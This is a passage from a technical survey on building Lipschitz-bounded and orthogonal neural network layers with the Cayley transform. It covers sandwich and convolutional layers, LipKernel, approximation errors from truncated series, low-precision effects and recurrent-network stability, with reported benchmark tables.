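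### The sandwich layer

Because each weight matrix depends on the parameters of two layers, the formula is awkward to program. Wang and Manchester remove this dependence by dividing the network in different places. Instead of ending a layer at the activation, they split each Wₖ between Bₖ and Aₖ₋₁ᵀ. The activation then sits between the A and B of a single layer:

h_out = √2·AᵀΨ σ(√2·Ψ⁻¹B h_in + b).

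This is the sandwich layer. The network multiplies its input by √γ, applies sandwich layers, and ends with a linear layer √γ·B_L h + b_L. It computes the same function as before, but each layer now has its own parameters.

Every sandwich layer is 1-Lipschitz. To see this, first combine Ψ with the activation. The function Ψσ(Ψ⁻¹v + b) still acts on each number separately with slopes between 0 and 1, so let Δz be the change in its output. Since AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ,

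‖Δh_out‖² = 2‖AᵀΔz‖² = 2‖Δz‖² − 2‖BᵀΔz‖².

The slope condition gives ‖Δz‖² ≤ √2·ΔzᵀBΔh_in. Substituting this leads to

‖Δh_in‖² − ‖Δh_out‖² ≥ ‖Δh_in − √2·BᵀΔz‖² ≥ 0.

The network's bound is thus still a product of layer bounds, but these layers fit together much better than the weight matrices do.

B maps the layer's input to the hidden units, and A combines the results into the output. If the activation were the identity, the layer would multiply its input by 2AᵀB, which can be any matrix of norm at most 1. With tanh, an entry ψ of Ψ changes the activation to ψ·tanh(v/ψ + b), which levels off at ±ψ instead of ±1. With ReLU, Ψ only rescales the bias, because ψ·ReLU(v/ψ + b) = ReLU(v + ψb). In the scalar example, weights of 2 and 1/2 therefore give the same functions as two weights of 1, though Ψ may still affect training.

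The guarantee requires an activation that acts on each number separately, so it doesn't cover MaxMin, the activation that works best with orthogonal weights.

*Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley transform* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reaches an equivalent formula by measuring distance differently between layers. It replaces ‖Δz‖² with ΔzᵀQΔz, where Q is a different semidefinite matrix for each layer. No layer can increase this measure, and at the output it is ‖Δz‖² again. *LipSSM* (2026) applies a similar idea to stacked state-space models, which process a sequence by updating an internal state.

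Methods other than the Cayley transform can also satisfy the constraints. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) limits matrices with the formula γW(αI + WᵀW)^(−1/2), where W is free and α is positive. A singular value s of W becomes γs/√(α + s²), which approaches γ as s grows but never reaches it. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library, keeps the sandwich layer but proposes another way to build the orthogonal matrix inside it.

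### Fitting a square wave

Wang and Manchester tested how close a network's steepest slope comes to its permitted maximum. They trained networks to fit a square wave, which jumps between 0 and 1 at x = −1, 0 and 1. A jump has no finite slope, so reducing the error favors a network as steep as its bound allows. Each network had 8 hidden layers and about 130,000 parameters. Sandwich layers have more parameters for the same width, so they had 86 units instead of 128.

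The comparison also included AOL, which rescales the columns of an unconstrained matrix so that its norm is at most 1, and SLL, a residual layer with a built-in Lipschitz bound. After training, Wang and Manchester used gradients to search for the pair of inputs with the largest ratio of output distance to input distance. The table gives this ratio as a percentage of the certified bound.

| Certified bound | Orthogonal | AOL | SLL | Sandwich |
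|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.1 | 77.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 72.8 | 45.2 | 90.5 | 99.3 |
| 10 | 64.5 | 47.9 | 67.9 | 94.0 |

At a bound of 10, the steepest slope found was about 9.4 for the sandwich network and 6.5 for the orthogonal one. The best possible fit crosses each jump with a slope of 10, and the sandwich network came closest to that fit. SLL matched the sandwich network at a bound of 1 but fell behind as the bound rose.

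Wang and Manchester also examined the layers separately at a bound of 1. Each AOL, orthogonal and sandwich layer came within 1% of its own bound, so the slopes of the AOL and orthogonal networks fell below the network bound because of how their layers combined. The norms of the sandwich network's weight matrices multiplied to about 65.9, although the network's actual bound was 1.

This number measures how loose the norm-product bound is, not how much more the network can do. Rescaling hidden ReLU units can raise the product without changing the function. Suppose two ReLU units each copy one input to one output with weights of 1. Multiplying one unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the output unchanged, but raises the product of the norms from 1 to 10.

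A one-dimensional fit is a good test of tightness, because a search along a line is unlikely to underestimate the steepest slope by much. The loose bound also hurt the fit, since the orthogonal network could not become steep enough to match the jumps. But the experiments used ReLU by default, which makes orthogonal networks less steep than their bound allows. Some of the gap may therefore come from the activation, and MaxMin might have narrowed it.

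The square-wave test is weak evidence of how well a network classifies, because a network can use all of its permitted slope and still classify badly. Fitting a square wave requires steepness along a single line, while an image classifier has thousands of inputs and needs large margins between classes without reacting strongly to irrelevant changes.

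## Applying the transform to convolutions

A convolutional layer computes each pixel of its output from a small patch of the input, using the same weights everywhere. Each pixel has several channels, such as red, green and blue at the first layer and often 64 or more at later ones. With a k×k kernel and c_in input channels, each patch holds k²·c_in values. The layer multiplies these values by the kernel, reshaped into a matrix with c_out rows and k²·c_in columns.

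The whole layer is also linear, so a much larger matrix maps the entire input image to the entire output. For a 32×32 image with 64 channels in and out, that matrix has 65,536 rows and columns. A convolution is orthogonal if this full matrix is orthogonal. Inverting a matrix of that size at every training step is impractical. Constraining the reshaped kernel instead takes less computation, but it does not generally make the full matrix orthogonal.

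### Why an orthogonal kernel is not enough

The patches overlap, so a semi-orthogonal reshaped kernel does not make the convolution orthogonal. For example, on a row of single-channel pixels, the kernel (1/√2, 1/√2) reshapes to a single row of norm 1, which is semi-orthogonal. The layer adds each pixel to its neighbour and divides by √2, so it scales a row of ones by √2 and maps the alternating row 1, −1, 1, −1 to zero.

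Each pixel of an image belongs to at most k² patches, so the squared lengths of the patches add up to at most k² times the squared length of the image. With a semi-orthogonal reshaped kernel, the convolution's norm is therefore at most k. Dividing the kernel by k makes the layer 1-Lipschitz but does not make it orthogonal. In the example, where each pixel belongs to two patches, dividing by √2 gives the averaging kernel (1/2, 1/2), which still maps the alternating row to zero.

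Trockman and Kolter tested this method, reshaped kernel orthogonalization (RKO), with an iterative algorithm and with the Cayley transform. They say it limits the convolution's singular values to 1, which is true only after the division. RKO came within two percentage points of their orthogonal convolution in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. It did worse at estimating the Wasserstein distance, reaching 9.18 compared with the orthogonal convolution's 10.72.

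### One small matrix per frequency

The orthogonal convolution relies on the Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves. The convolution must be circular, so a kernel reaching past one edge of the image wraps around to the opposite edge. Shifting a wave with this wraparound multiplies it by a complex number of absolute value 1. A circular convolution is a weighted sum of such shifts, so it turns each wave into a multiple of itself.

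A convolution with c channels multiplies the c amplitudes at each frequency by a c×c complex matrix. An n×n image has n² frequencies, so in the Fourier basis the full matrix is block diagonal, with n² blocks. Because the Fourier transform, suitably scaled, preserves length, the convolution is orthogonal exactly when every block is unitary.

Trockman and Kolter's algorithm has four steps:

1. Pad the free kernel with zeros to the size of the image, and apply the fast Fourier transform (FFT) to the kernel and the input.
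2. At each frequency, take the kernel's matrix W and compute A = W − W*, where W* is the conjugate transpose. A is skew-Hermitian (A* = −A), the complex counterpart of skew-symmetric.
3. Multiply the input's amplitudes at that frequency by (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.
4. Apply the inverse FFT.

The Cayley transform gives a unitary matrix by the same algebra as in the real case. If the numbers of input and output channels differ, step 3 uses the extended Cayley transform with conjugate transposes.

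In a small example, the input is a row of four pixels with one channel, and the free kernel has a single nonzero weight, so it outputs 0.5 times the pixel on the left. At the four frequencies, W is 0.5, −0.5i, −0.5 and 0.5i, so A is 0, −i, 0 and i. The Cayley transform gives 1, i, 1 and −i, and the inverse FFT turns these into the kernel (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Its squares add up to 1, and it is perpendicular to its other circular shifts, as an orthogonal convolution requires.

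For a real kernel, the matrices at opposite frequencies are complex conjugates. Sums, products and inverses of conjugate matrices are also conjugates, so the Cayley transform keeps this symmetry and the inverse FFT returns a real kernel. Trockman and Kolter prove the same result by treating the Fourier transform as a change of basis. Their algorithm computes the Cayley transform of the full convolution matrix, which is real.

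Like the ordinary transform, the algorithm therefore cannot produce an orthogonal convolution with an eigenvalue of −1. One example is the convolution that shifts an image of even width horizontally by one pixel, because it reverses the sign of a pattern whose columns alternate between 1 and −1.

Trockman and Kolter tested the layer in 32-bit arithmetic by passing random inputs through convolutions from a residual network, before and after training. The ratio of output length to input length stayed between 0.99999 and 1.00001, except in layers that reduce the number of channels. Random inputs are unlikely to reveal stretching in only a few directions, but the layer's construction prevents such stretching except for rounding errors.

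### What the layer costs

Conjugate symmetry nearly halves the number of inverses, because the inverse at each frequency determines the one at the opposite frequency. For a 32×32 image, this leaves 32 × 17 = 544 frequencies. With 64 channels, the layer inverts 544 complex 64×64 matrices, which a graphics processor can do in parallel. Inverting the full matrix would take about half a million times as much work.

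In general, the work for the inverses grows as n²c³. A larger kernel doesn't increase this work, because step 1 pads every kernel to the size of the image. Trockman and Kolter found that 5×5 kernels improved accuracy, while 7×7 and 9×9 were slightly worse. A larger image requires more inverses because it has more frequencies. At 224×224 pixels, a common size for photographs, the layer needs 224 × 113 = 25,312 inverses, about 47 times as many as at 32×32.

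The table gives their training times in seconds per pass through CIFAR-10. BCOP is a 2019 method that builds orthogonal kernels without the Fourier transform, and KWLarge is a convolutional network without residual connections.

| Network | Cayley | BCOP | Ordinary convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KWLarge | 9.0 | 20.8 | – |
| KWLarge, six times wider | 133 | 1,051 | – |
| ResNet9 | 43.9 | 48.0 | 14.6 |
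| WideResNet10-10 | 211 | 109 | 48.4 |

The Cayley layer was slowest compared with ordinary convolutions on the WideResNet, where it took more than four times as long. This network has many channels at layers where the image is still large.

### Edges, kernel size and strides

A convolution that wraps around the image treats the left and right edges of a photograph as neighbours, although they show unrelated parts of the scene. Most networks instead pad the image with zeros. Trockman and Kolter expect wrapping to do little harm when the subject is near the centre.

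The final kernel is usually as large as the image, even if the free kernel is small. In the four-pixel example, one free weight produced a kernel that covered the whole row. After training, a program can store the unitary matrices instead of recomputing them, but for the 64-channel layer they contain about 4.5 million real numbers, compared with 36,864 in an ordinary 3×3 kernel.

The method also does not directly support strides. A convolution with stride 2 keeps every second pixel in each direction and so discards three quarters of its output. It can preserve length only if it has at least four times as many output channels as input channels, which Trockman and Kolter found inefficient. They instead used invertible downsampling before an ordinary Cayley convolution. The downsampling moves the four pixels of each 2×2 square into four separate channels. A 3×32×32 image becomes 12×16×16, with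 the same 3,072 numbers in a different order, so its length does not change.

The extra channels can require much more computation. Downsampling 64 channels at 32×32 gives 256 channels at 16×16, and a convolution that keeps all 256 must invert 144 matrices of size 256×256. This takes about 17 times as much work as inverting the 544 matrices of size 64×64 needed without downsampling. Reducing the number of output channels makes the matrices smaller, but the layer then no longer preserves the length of every input.

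Wang and Manchester use the same method for a convolutional sandwich layer. At each frequency, the extended Cayley transform produces the two matrices that go before and after the activation. Because the activation acts on pixels, the layer has to leave the Fourier domain to apply it and then return. On 32×32 images, their smallest sandwich network took 19 seconds per pass through the data, and their smallest orthogonal network took 20. The largest networks took 78 and 55 seconds, respectively.

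### Constraining the kernel itself

A method that works directly on the kernel avoids both the Fourier transform and the wrap-around. In 2023, Pauli and colleagues found one for signals with a single direction, such as heartbeat recordings. It reads the signal one step at a time. For a kernel of length ℓ, a memory m stores the previous ℓ − 1 inputs. With current input u, each step computes

m_next = Sm + Eu and y = Kv, where v stacks m and u.

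S shifts the memory by one place and drops the oldest input, and E writes u into the empty place. Both contain only 0s and 1s. K is the reshaped kernel, so it contains all the trainable weights except the bias.

The length of v is the wrong measure for K, because adding its square over all steps counts each input ℓ times. Pauli and colleagues use a different measure. For a positive definite matrix P, let F be the symmetric matrix that satisfies

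vᵀFv = ‖u‖² + mᵀPm − m_nextᵀP m_next.

Adding this over the whole signal cancels nearly all the P terms, because each step's m_next is the next step's m. If the memory starts at zero, the total is at most the squared length of the input.

Now suppose that F is also positive definite. It then has a Cholesky factor R, a triangular matrix with RᵀR = F. Let the extended Cayley transform produce a semi-orthogonal matrix U, and set K = UᵀR. Since Uᵀ never lengthens a vector,

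‖Kv‖² ≤ ‖Rv‖² = vᵀFv

at every step. Adding up the steps shows that the output is no longer than the input. The convolution is therefore 1-Lipschitz for signals of any length. The empty memory at the start corresponds to padding with zeros.

It remains to find a P that makes F positive definite. The condition is that T = P⁻¹ makes T − STSᵀ − EEᵀ positive definite. Pauli and colleagues set this expression equal to HᵀH + εI, where H is a free matrix and ε is a small positive number. The solution is

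T = Σ Sʲ(EEᵀ + HᵀH + εI)(Sᵀ)ʲ, for j from 0 to ℓ − 2.

The sum ends there because ℓ − 1 shifts empty the memory. In control theory, a sum of this form is called a controllability Gramian, which measures how strongly inputs can move a system's state in each direction.

With one channel and a kernel of length 2, the memory is a single number, S is 0 and E is 1. Then T = 1 + h² + ε, P = 1/T, and F is diagonal with entries P and 1 − P. Each input belongs to two patches, with weight 1 − P when it arrives and P one step later, so the weights add up to 1. RKO in effect gives it a weight of 1/2 both times.

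The flexible weights allow more kernels than RKO does. For example, P = 0.2 and U = (√0.2, √0.8) give K = (0.2, 0.8), whose convolution has norm 1. RKO cannot produce this kernel because it has length 0.825, and all RKO kernels of this size have length 0.707 after the division.

When an activation follows the convolution, the method combines F with the activation multipliers from the sandwich derivation. The Cayley transform then produces one block that goes into the kernel and another that determines the measure the next layer uses in place of ‖u‖².

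Pauli and colleagues tested the method on recordings of five types of heartbeat. Unconstrained networks reached 94.9% accuracy, with a certified Lipschitz bound of 147. Limiting the bound to 50 lowered accuracy only to 94.7%, but limits of 10 and 5 lowered it to 90.0% and 84.8%. Penalizing large weights instead gave 92.4% accuracy with a certified bound of 45.7, so limiting the bound directly gave higher accuracy at a similar bound.

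### LipKernel

LipKernel (Pauli et al., 2024) extends this method to images by using two memories, one for each direction. In general, no formula gives a suitable P for two directions. In a convolution, however, one memory does not depend on the other, so LipKernel can solve for the independent memory's part of P first and then for the rest, each with a finite sum.

For a 3×3 kernel, two of the three rows can be chosen freely, and the formula computes the third with the Cayley transform. If the free rows are large, the layer may stretch its input a lot, but the measure it passes on makes the next layer's weights smaller. Pauli and colleagues prove that every kernel from the formula satisfies the matrix inequality. They do not prove the converse, so the formula may miss some valid kernels.

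Training still requires inverting matrices, but their size depends on the kernel rather than the image. With 64 channels, the matrices have at most 192 rows for a 3×3 kernel and at most 320 for a 5×5 kernel. After training, the layer is an ordinary convolution with a small kernel and can use zero padding, strides and pooling.

Pauli and colleagues timed single layers with random weights on a notebook computer, varying the number of channels, image size and kernel size. LipKernel took from less than 1 millisecond to around 100 milliseconds, while the orthogonal and sandwich layers in the Fourier domain took from around 10 milliseconds to more than 10 seconds. This difference can determine whether a network is fast enough for a robot that needs a new output 100 times a second.

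Some of the gap is avoidable, because Pauli and colleagues count the inverses as part of running a Fourier-domain layer. The inverses depend only on the weights, so a program can compute them once after training and store the resulting matrices. The 64-channel layer then needs about 9 million real multiplications for the 544 frequencies, plus the FFTs, compared with about 38 million for an ordinary 3×3 convolution. The stored matrices take far more memory, so LipKernel could still be faster in a timing that used them, but probably by much less than a factor of 100.

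They also compared accuracy on MNIST digits, using a small network with two stride-2 convolutions and ReLU activations. Each cell in the table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255.

| Lipschitz bound | Orthogonal | Sandwich | LipKernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 92.9% | 97.3% / 96.3% | 96.6% / 95.6% |
| 2 | 97.7% / 96.3% | 98.9% / 98.2% | 98.2% / 97.1% |
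| 4 | 98.8% / 97.4% | 99.3% / 98.4% | 98.9% / 97.5% |

LipKernel was slightly less accurate than the sandwich network at every bound. It was clearly more accurate than the orthogonal network at a bound of 1, but only barely at 4. Using ReLU puts the orthogonal layers at a disadvantage. MNIST is an easy data set, so these results are weak evidence of how the networks would compare on harder images.

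### Choosing a construction

For images of about 32×32 pixels, the Fourier-domain layers are practical to train, and large kernels require no extra computation. The orthogonal version suits very deep networks, where preserving gradients matters most. The sandwich version is better when the network has to use as much of its Lipschitz bound as possible. Both can reduce the image size a few times through invertible downsampling.

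At 224×224 pixels, working in the Fourier domain requires so many matrix inverses that an explicit kernel is preferable. LipKernel's training cost does not depend on image size, but its published accuracy tests use only MNIST. The evidence at this scale is stronger for the *Orthogonium* library. Its default orthogonal convolution does not need the Cayley transform, supports strides directly, and took at most 1.13 times as long as an ordinary convolution on ImageNet.

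If the trained network must run quickly on a small device, LipKernel is the most suitable of the Cayley-based methods, because its layers run as ordinary convolutions after training. On a server with enough memory, storing the Fourier-domain matrices after training may be fast enough, and the sandwich layer's slightly higher accuracy may then matter more.

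## Computing the transform quickly and what approximation costs

A program has to recompute the Cayley transform after every weight update. For an n×n matrix, it can solve the linear system

(I + A)Q = I − A

for Q. The solver first factors I + A into two triangular matrices, which takes about ⅔n³ additions and multiplications. Finding the n columns of Q takes about 2n³ more. Multiplying two n×n matrices also takes 2n³, so the exact transform needs about as much arithmetic as one and a third matrix products.

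### When the exact transform is cheap

Applying Q to N input vectors takes 2n²N operations, so the transform adds a fraction 4n/(3N) to the arithmetic of the forward pass. With 512 units and a batch of 128 vectors, the transform takes over five times as much arithmetic as the layer itself. A recurrent network of the same size that reads 128 images of 784 pixels, one pixel at a time, multiplies about 100,000 vectors by Q per update, and the fraction falls below 1%. For a layer of width 4,096 in a language model that processes half a million tokens per update, it is about 1%. The transform adds proportionally more to the actual running time, because graphics processors run matrix products much closer to full speed than factorizations.

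Solving (I + A)Q = I − A for Q is better than computing (I + A)⁻¹ and multiplying it by I − A. The inverse and the product take about 2n³ operations each, and together they take about 1.5 times as many as the solve. Solving also keeps the difference between the two sides of the equation near the level of rounding error, which multiplying by the inverse does not guarantee. The identity Q = 2(I + A)⁻¹ − I avoids the product and is about as accurate as the solve when the norm of A is moderate.

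Rounding errors stay small because I + A is well conditioned. If A has eigenvalues iλ, the singular values of I + A are √(1 + λ²), so none is below 1. The ratio of the largest to the smallest, which limits how much a solve can magnify errors, is therefore at most the largest singular value, which is about 10 when the largest λ is 10.

For the extended transform, the solver factors I + Z once and uses the factors for both blocks. If the weight matrix has many more rows than columns, most of the work is computing YᵀY and the bottom block, which grows only linearly with the number of rows. A 1,000×10 weight takes about 400,000 operations, compared with 2.7 billion if it is padded to 1,000×1,000.

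### Storing the result and splitting A into blocks

A program that stores Q as an ordinary weight after training can also merge it with any linear map directly before or after it. *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) trains rotations that spread a language model's activations more evenly, so that the model loses less accuracy when it stores numbers in few bits. The rotations in the attention layers merge completely into the neighbouring weights. In the feed-forward blocks, a nonlinearity lies between the rotation and the weights before it, so the rotation remains a separate multiplication and adds 3.2–5.1% to the block's running time.

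That feed-forward rotation acts on 11,008 coordinates, too many for a full transform at every step. Bento and Seabra make A block-diagonal, with 172 blocks of size 64×64 and zeros elsewhere. The transform of a block-diagonal matrix is also block-diagonal, so each block can be transformed separately. For n coordinates and block size b, the work grows as nb² instead of n³, about 30,000 times less here. The exact transform still accounted for most of the training time their method added.

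The restriction also removes most of the possible rotations. A has about 347,000 free parameters instead of 60.6 million, and coordinates in different blocks never mix. POET avoids this limit by choosing new random blocks each time it merges its learned rotation into the weights. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a product of enough rotations on random blocks can represent any orthogonal matrix. For 512 coordinates and blocks of 256, the proof requires over 25,000 factors, although their heuristic argument suggests about 50 are enough. One of their training runs at this size had 750 factors.

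*POET-X* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the use of such blocks by multiplying them as a batch of small matrices instead of building the full matrix, zeros included. This was about 2.3 times as fast. It also applies the rotations to the layer's inputs and outputs instead of multiplying them into the weight matrix at every step.

Small blocks can make approximation unnecessary. *CORA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes language models by rotating slices of the pretrained weights, and it uses the exact transform. The exact transform gives orthogonal blocks however large A becomes, so the method needs no penalty to keep A small.

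### Fixed-point iteration

Large blocks, or very many small ones, make it attractive to replace the solve with matrix products. Li and colleagues did this in their 2020 optimizer, which updates a stored orthogonal matrix W to

Y = (I − (α/2)A)⁻¹(I + (α/2)A)W.

Here A comes from the gradient and α is the step length. Multiplying both sides by I − (α/2)A and rearranging gives

Y = W + (α/2)A(W + Y).

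The unknown Y is on both sides, so the program starts with the estimate Y₀ = W + αAW and repeatedly inserts the latest estimate into the right side:

Yₛ₊₁ = W + (α/2)A(W + Yₛ).

The exact Y satisfies the same equation. Subtracting one from the other leaves

Yₛ₊₁ − Y = (α/2)A(Yₛ − Y),

so each iteration multiplies the error by at most r = α‖A‖/2. The iteration converges whenever r is below 1. Li and colleagues use two iterations and limit α so that r is at most 0.5. At that limit, two iterations can still shrink some directions by 10%, and the optimizer carries the error into the next update because it stores the result. Ordinary training steps are usually much smaller.

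Sengupta, Wang and Brunswic (2026), in *JPmHC*, use the iteration with W = I to compute weights directly. Their networks carry several parallel copies of the signal, called streams, and mix them with a small orthogonal matrix between layers. The network computes a new mixing matrix for every token at every layer, so they use two iterations instead of the exact transform, which would need a linear solve each time.

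They also derive how far the result is from orthogonal. In the plane where A has its largest eigenvalue, one iteration gives a singular value of √(1 + 4r⁴), and two give √(1 − 4r⁴(1 − r²)). The second iteration hardly reduces the size of the deviation when r is small, but it turns stretching into shrinking. Three iterations also shrink, four and five stretch, and six and seven shrink again.

At a fixed α, r grows with the size of the matrix. Sengupta and colleagues measured r for random inputs with α = 0.1. The last column gives how many iterations their rule requires to keep every eigenvalue of YᵀY within 0.001 of 1.

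| Streams | r | Smallest singular value after two iterations | Iterations required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.999 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.981 | 5 |
| 16 | 0.49 | 0.908 | 11 |

Their experiments used four streams. One model applies 84 mixing matrices in a row, so even with the tolerance of 0.001, the product could stretch or shrink a signal by about 4% in the worst case. In their language-model runs, the shrinkage did not build up with depth as they had predicted.

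### Truncated Neumann series

The Neumann series replaces an inverse with a sum of powers:

(I − A)⁻¹ = I + A + A² + A³ + ...

The Neumann series for the inverse in the Cayley transform converges if ‖A‖ is below 1, and a program stops after a few terms. Some trained networks need an A with a larger norm. Helfrich and colleagues' initialization, for example, already gives A eigenvalues up to 1 in absolute value.

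Mucllari, Zadorozhnyy and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal Gated Recurrent Unit with Neumann-Cayley Transformation*, use that initialization and avoid the problem by applying the series only to the latest change in A. Suppose the program has stored C = (I + A)⁻¹ and the optimizer changes A to A − δ. The new inverse is

(I + A − δ)⁻¹ = (I + Cδ + (Cδ)² + ...)C.

C never lengthens a vector, so the series converges whenever ‖δ‖ is below 1, however large A is. Mucllari and colleagues keep the terms up to (Cδ)², and in their test the norm of Cδ stayed well below 1. Small errors accumulate in C, so they recompute it with an exact inverse every 20 to 50 steps in their synthetic tasks.

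Each of these updates takes three matrix products, which is more arithmetic than an exact solve, so any gain in speed comes from how efficiently the hardware multiplies matrices. Mucllari and colleagues timed the series against a least-squares routine, which takes more arithmetic than an ordinary linear solve, so the comparison favours the series.

POET applies the series to A itself, in what Qiu and colleagues call the Cayley–Neumann parameterization:

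Qₖ = (I + A)(I + A + A² + ... + Aᵏ).

They report that the approximation made training a model of 1.3 billion parameters 1.5 times as fast, and that a special routine for building skew-symmetric matrices made it a further 1.3 times as fast. Multiplied together, these factors give a speedup of about 2, roughly half the total of 3.8 that they report.

For k = 3, the product expands to

Q₃ = I + 2A + 2A² + 2A³ + A⁴.

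POET-X computes this polynomial in one fused operation on the graphics processor. It loads A and A² into fast memory once, computes the higher powers there and sums the terms. This was about 3 times as fast as a standard PyTorch version for blocks of size 256, and 1.9 times as fast for blocks of size 512. Qiu and colleagues did not time it against an exact solve.

POET-X also stores only the entries of A above the diagonal, which halves the memory for the parameters, their gradients and Adam's running averages. The original POET paper already describes this scheme.

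### Which truncations stretch and which shrink

Multiplying the truncated series by I − A cancels all but two terms:

(I − A)(I + A + ... + Aᵏ) = I − Aᵏ⁺¹.

The approximate matrix is therefore

Qₖ = (I + A)(I − A)⁻¹(I − Aᵏ⁺¹).

The first two factors form the exact orthogonal matrix, so all the error comes from the last factor. For an eigenvalue iλ of A, the exact matrix preserves length and the last factor contributes a singular value of

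|1 − (iλ)ᵏ⁺¹|.

Powers of i cycle through i, −1, −i and 1, so the order k determines the direction of the error.

| k | Singular value | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + λ² | 1.0900 | 1.2500 | 2 |
| 2 | √(1 + λ⁶) | 1.0004 | 1.0078 | 1.41 |
| 3 | \|1 − λ⁴\| | 0.9919 | 0.9375 | 0 |
| 4 | √(1 + λ¹⁰) | 1.000003 | 1.0005 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1 + λ⁶ | 1.0007 | 1.0156 | 2 |

Among these orders, only k = 3 shrinks the direction, and the next order to do so is k = 7. At λ = 1, k = 3 removes the direction completely, and above about λ = 1.19 it stretches the direction, as the other orders do.

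Adding terms does not always preserve length better. At λ = 0.5, going from k = 2 to k = 3 halves the distance from the exact matrix, from 0.125 to 0.0625, but raises the error in length from 0.8% to 6%. This happens because the error in each plane is perpendicular to the correct output when k is even, which mostly changes the angle, and parallel to it when k is odd, which changes the length directly.

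Qiu and colleagues nevertheless measured smaller deviations from orthogonality with more terms. Their runs with different k may have learned different A, which would make the comparison different from the one in the table. With k = 1, which stretches most, training diverged. For their smaller models k = 2 or 3 was enough, but larger ones needed more terms to prevent exploding gradients.

Doubling the last term of the polynomial in POET-X, from A⁴ to 2A⁴, would improve it without extra matrix products. The new polynomial is exactly the result of three fixed-point iterations, and at λ = 0.5 its singular value is 0.976 instead of 0.938.

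These errors matter most when the network must be certified. Suppose each of 20 layers uses k = 2 and has an eigenvalue with λ = 0.5. The layers' norms multiply to 1.17, so a certificate computed as if the weights were orthogonal could overstate the safe radius by 17%. With k = 3, the assumed bound of 1 would still be valid, but a signal could lose over 70% of its length if it lay along the direction that each layer shrinks most.

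A certificate must therefore use the measured spectral norm of each matrix the network applies, unless the weights are replaced with the exact transform of the final A. This replacement changes the network slightly, so its accuracy needs to be retested.

### Low-precision arithmetic

Many language models train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant decimal digits. Rounding to this format changes the entries of a rotation matrix from 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.6016 and 0.8008, which raises its norm from 1 to 1.0016. A hundred layers with that norm have a combined Lipschitz bound of 1.17, even though the transform was exact before rounding.

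Sengupta and colleagues compute their mixing matrices in bfloat16 and point out that no number of iterations removes the resulting rounding error. Bento and Seabra compute the inverses and merge the rotations into the weights in 32-bit arithmetic, where relative rounding errors are about 6 × 10⁻⁸. At that precision, the exact transform loses little accuracy unless A is very large. Any numerical instability, which Qiu and colleagues give as one reason to avoid the inverse, is more likely to come from low precision or a very large A than from the formula itself.

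### Keeping A small

A series in A works only if the eigenvalues of A stay small throughout training, and small entries don't guarantee this. If the entries of a large n×n skew-symmetric matrix are random with typical size s, its largest eigenvalue is about 2s√n in absolute value. For entries of typical size 0.03, this is about 0.5 for a block of size 64 and about 1 for a block of size 256.

POET starts with A = 0 and resets it to zero every 400 steps. In POET-X the learning rate was at most 0.00025, and Adam moves each entry by roughly that much per step. If the steps have random directions, entries reach about 0.005 between resets, and a block of size 256 has a largest eigenvalue of about 0.16. If each entry always moves in the same direction, entries reach 0.1 and the largest eigenvalue could exceed 3. Resets make convergence likely but do not guarantee it, so a program should also monitor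 the norm of A.

Qiu and colleagues tested reset intervals from 5 to 1,600 steps on a model of 60 million parameters. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was lowest at 400 steps (25.3), slightly higher at 1,600 (25.6) and much higher at 5 (30.3). Each reset also chooses new coordinates to rotate, so the test does not isolate the effect of keeping A small.

Merging multiplies the approximate rotation into the stored weights, where any stretching or shrinking remains. With k = 3 and λ = 0.1, each merge shrinks a direction by 0.01%, and a thousand merges could shrink it by 10% if they all affected the same direction. This is unlikely because the coordinates are chosen randomly, and Qiu and colleagues found that the singular values of the weights barely changed during training. An exact solve just before each merge would prevent the errors from accumulating, and one solve every 400 steps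 would add negligible computation.

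## Evidence on training stability

Training is stable when gradients keep a usable size back to the earliest layers or time steps, and the error falls without sudden jumps or numerical overflow. Orthogonal matrices preserve the length of any vector they multiply, so using them as weights should help stabilize training.

The most direct test of training stability is to measure the norm of the gradient at different depths or time steps. To see whether stability makes a practical difference, researchers can check whether the error grows without limit or, as in the NB-LoRA experiments, measure the range of learning rates that work. The final error matters most to the network's users, but it is weaker evidence of stability because better starting weights, more tuning or a helpful restriction on the weights can also lower it. The baseline should therefore be similar in size and tuned as carefully.

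### Memory in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. At each step it computes a new state from the current input x and the previous state h:

h_new = σ(Ux + Wh).

When a recurrent network processes a sequence of 1,000 items, backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose of the recurrent weight matrix W about 1,000 times, so even small departures from orthogonality can make the gradient vanish or explode. By 2018 the usual remedy was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which adds learned gates that control what the network stores and discards. Helfrich and colleagues left out the gates in their network, scoRNN, and made W orthogonal with the Cayley transform and a fixed sign matrix.

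One test of scoRNN was the copying task, in which a network reads ten random symbols, a long run of blanks and a marker, and must then reproduce the symbols. A network that remembers nothing can only guess them, which gives an average error of about 0.020 for a delay of 1,000 steps. With about 22,000 parameters each, an LSTM and two earlier unitary networks stayed at the level of guessing or did not fully converge. scoRNN solved the task at delays of 1,000 and 2,000 steps, as did the network of Wisdom and colleagues, which updates a stored unitary matrix instead of parameterizing it. At the longer delay, Wisdom and colleagues' network stayed at the level of guessing for several thousand updates before solving the task, while scoRNN's error fell smoothly but more slowly.

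The second main test was classifying images of handwritten digits, read one pixel at a time. Scrambling the pixels in the same way for every image scatters neighbouring pixels across the 784 steps, so the network needs a longer memory. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly and the training time per pass through the data.

| Network | Units | Parameters | In order | Scrambled | Minutes |
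|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scoRNN | 170 | 16,000 | 97.3 | 94.3 | 5.3 |
| scoRNN | 512 | 137,000 | 98.5 | 96.6 | 11.2 |
| LSTM | 128 | 68,000 | 98.7 | 92.0 | 5.0 |
| LSTM | 256 | 270,000 | 98.9 | 92.9 | 5.2 |
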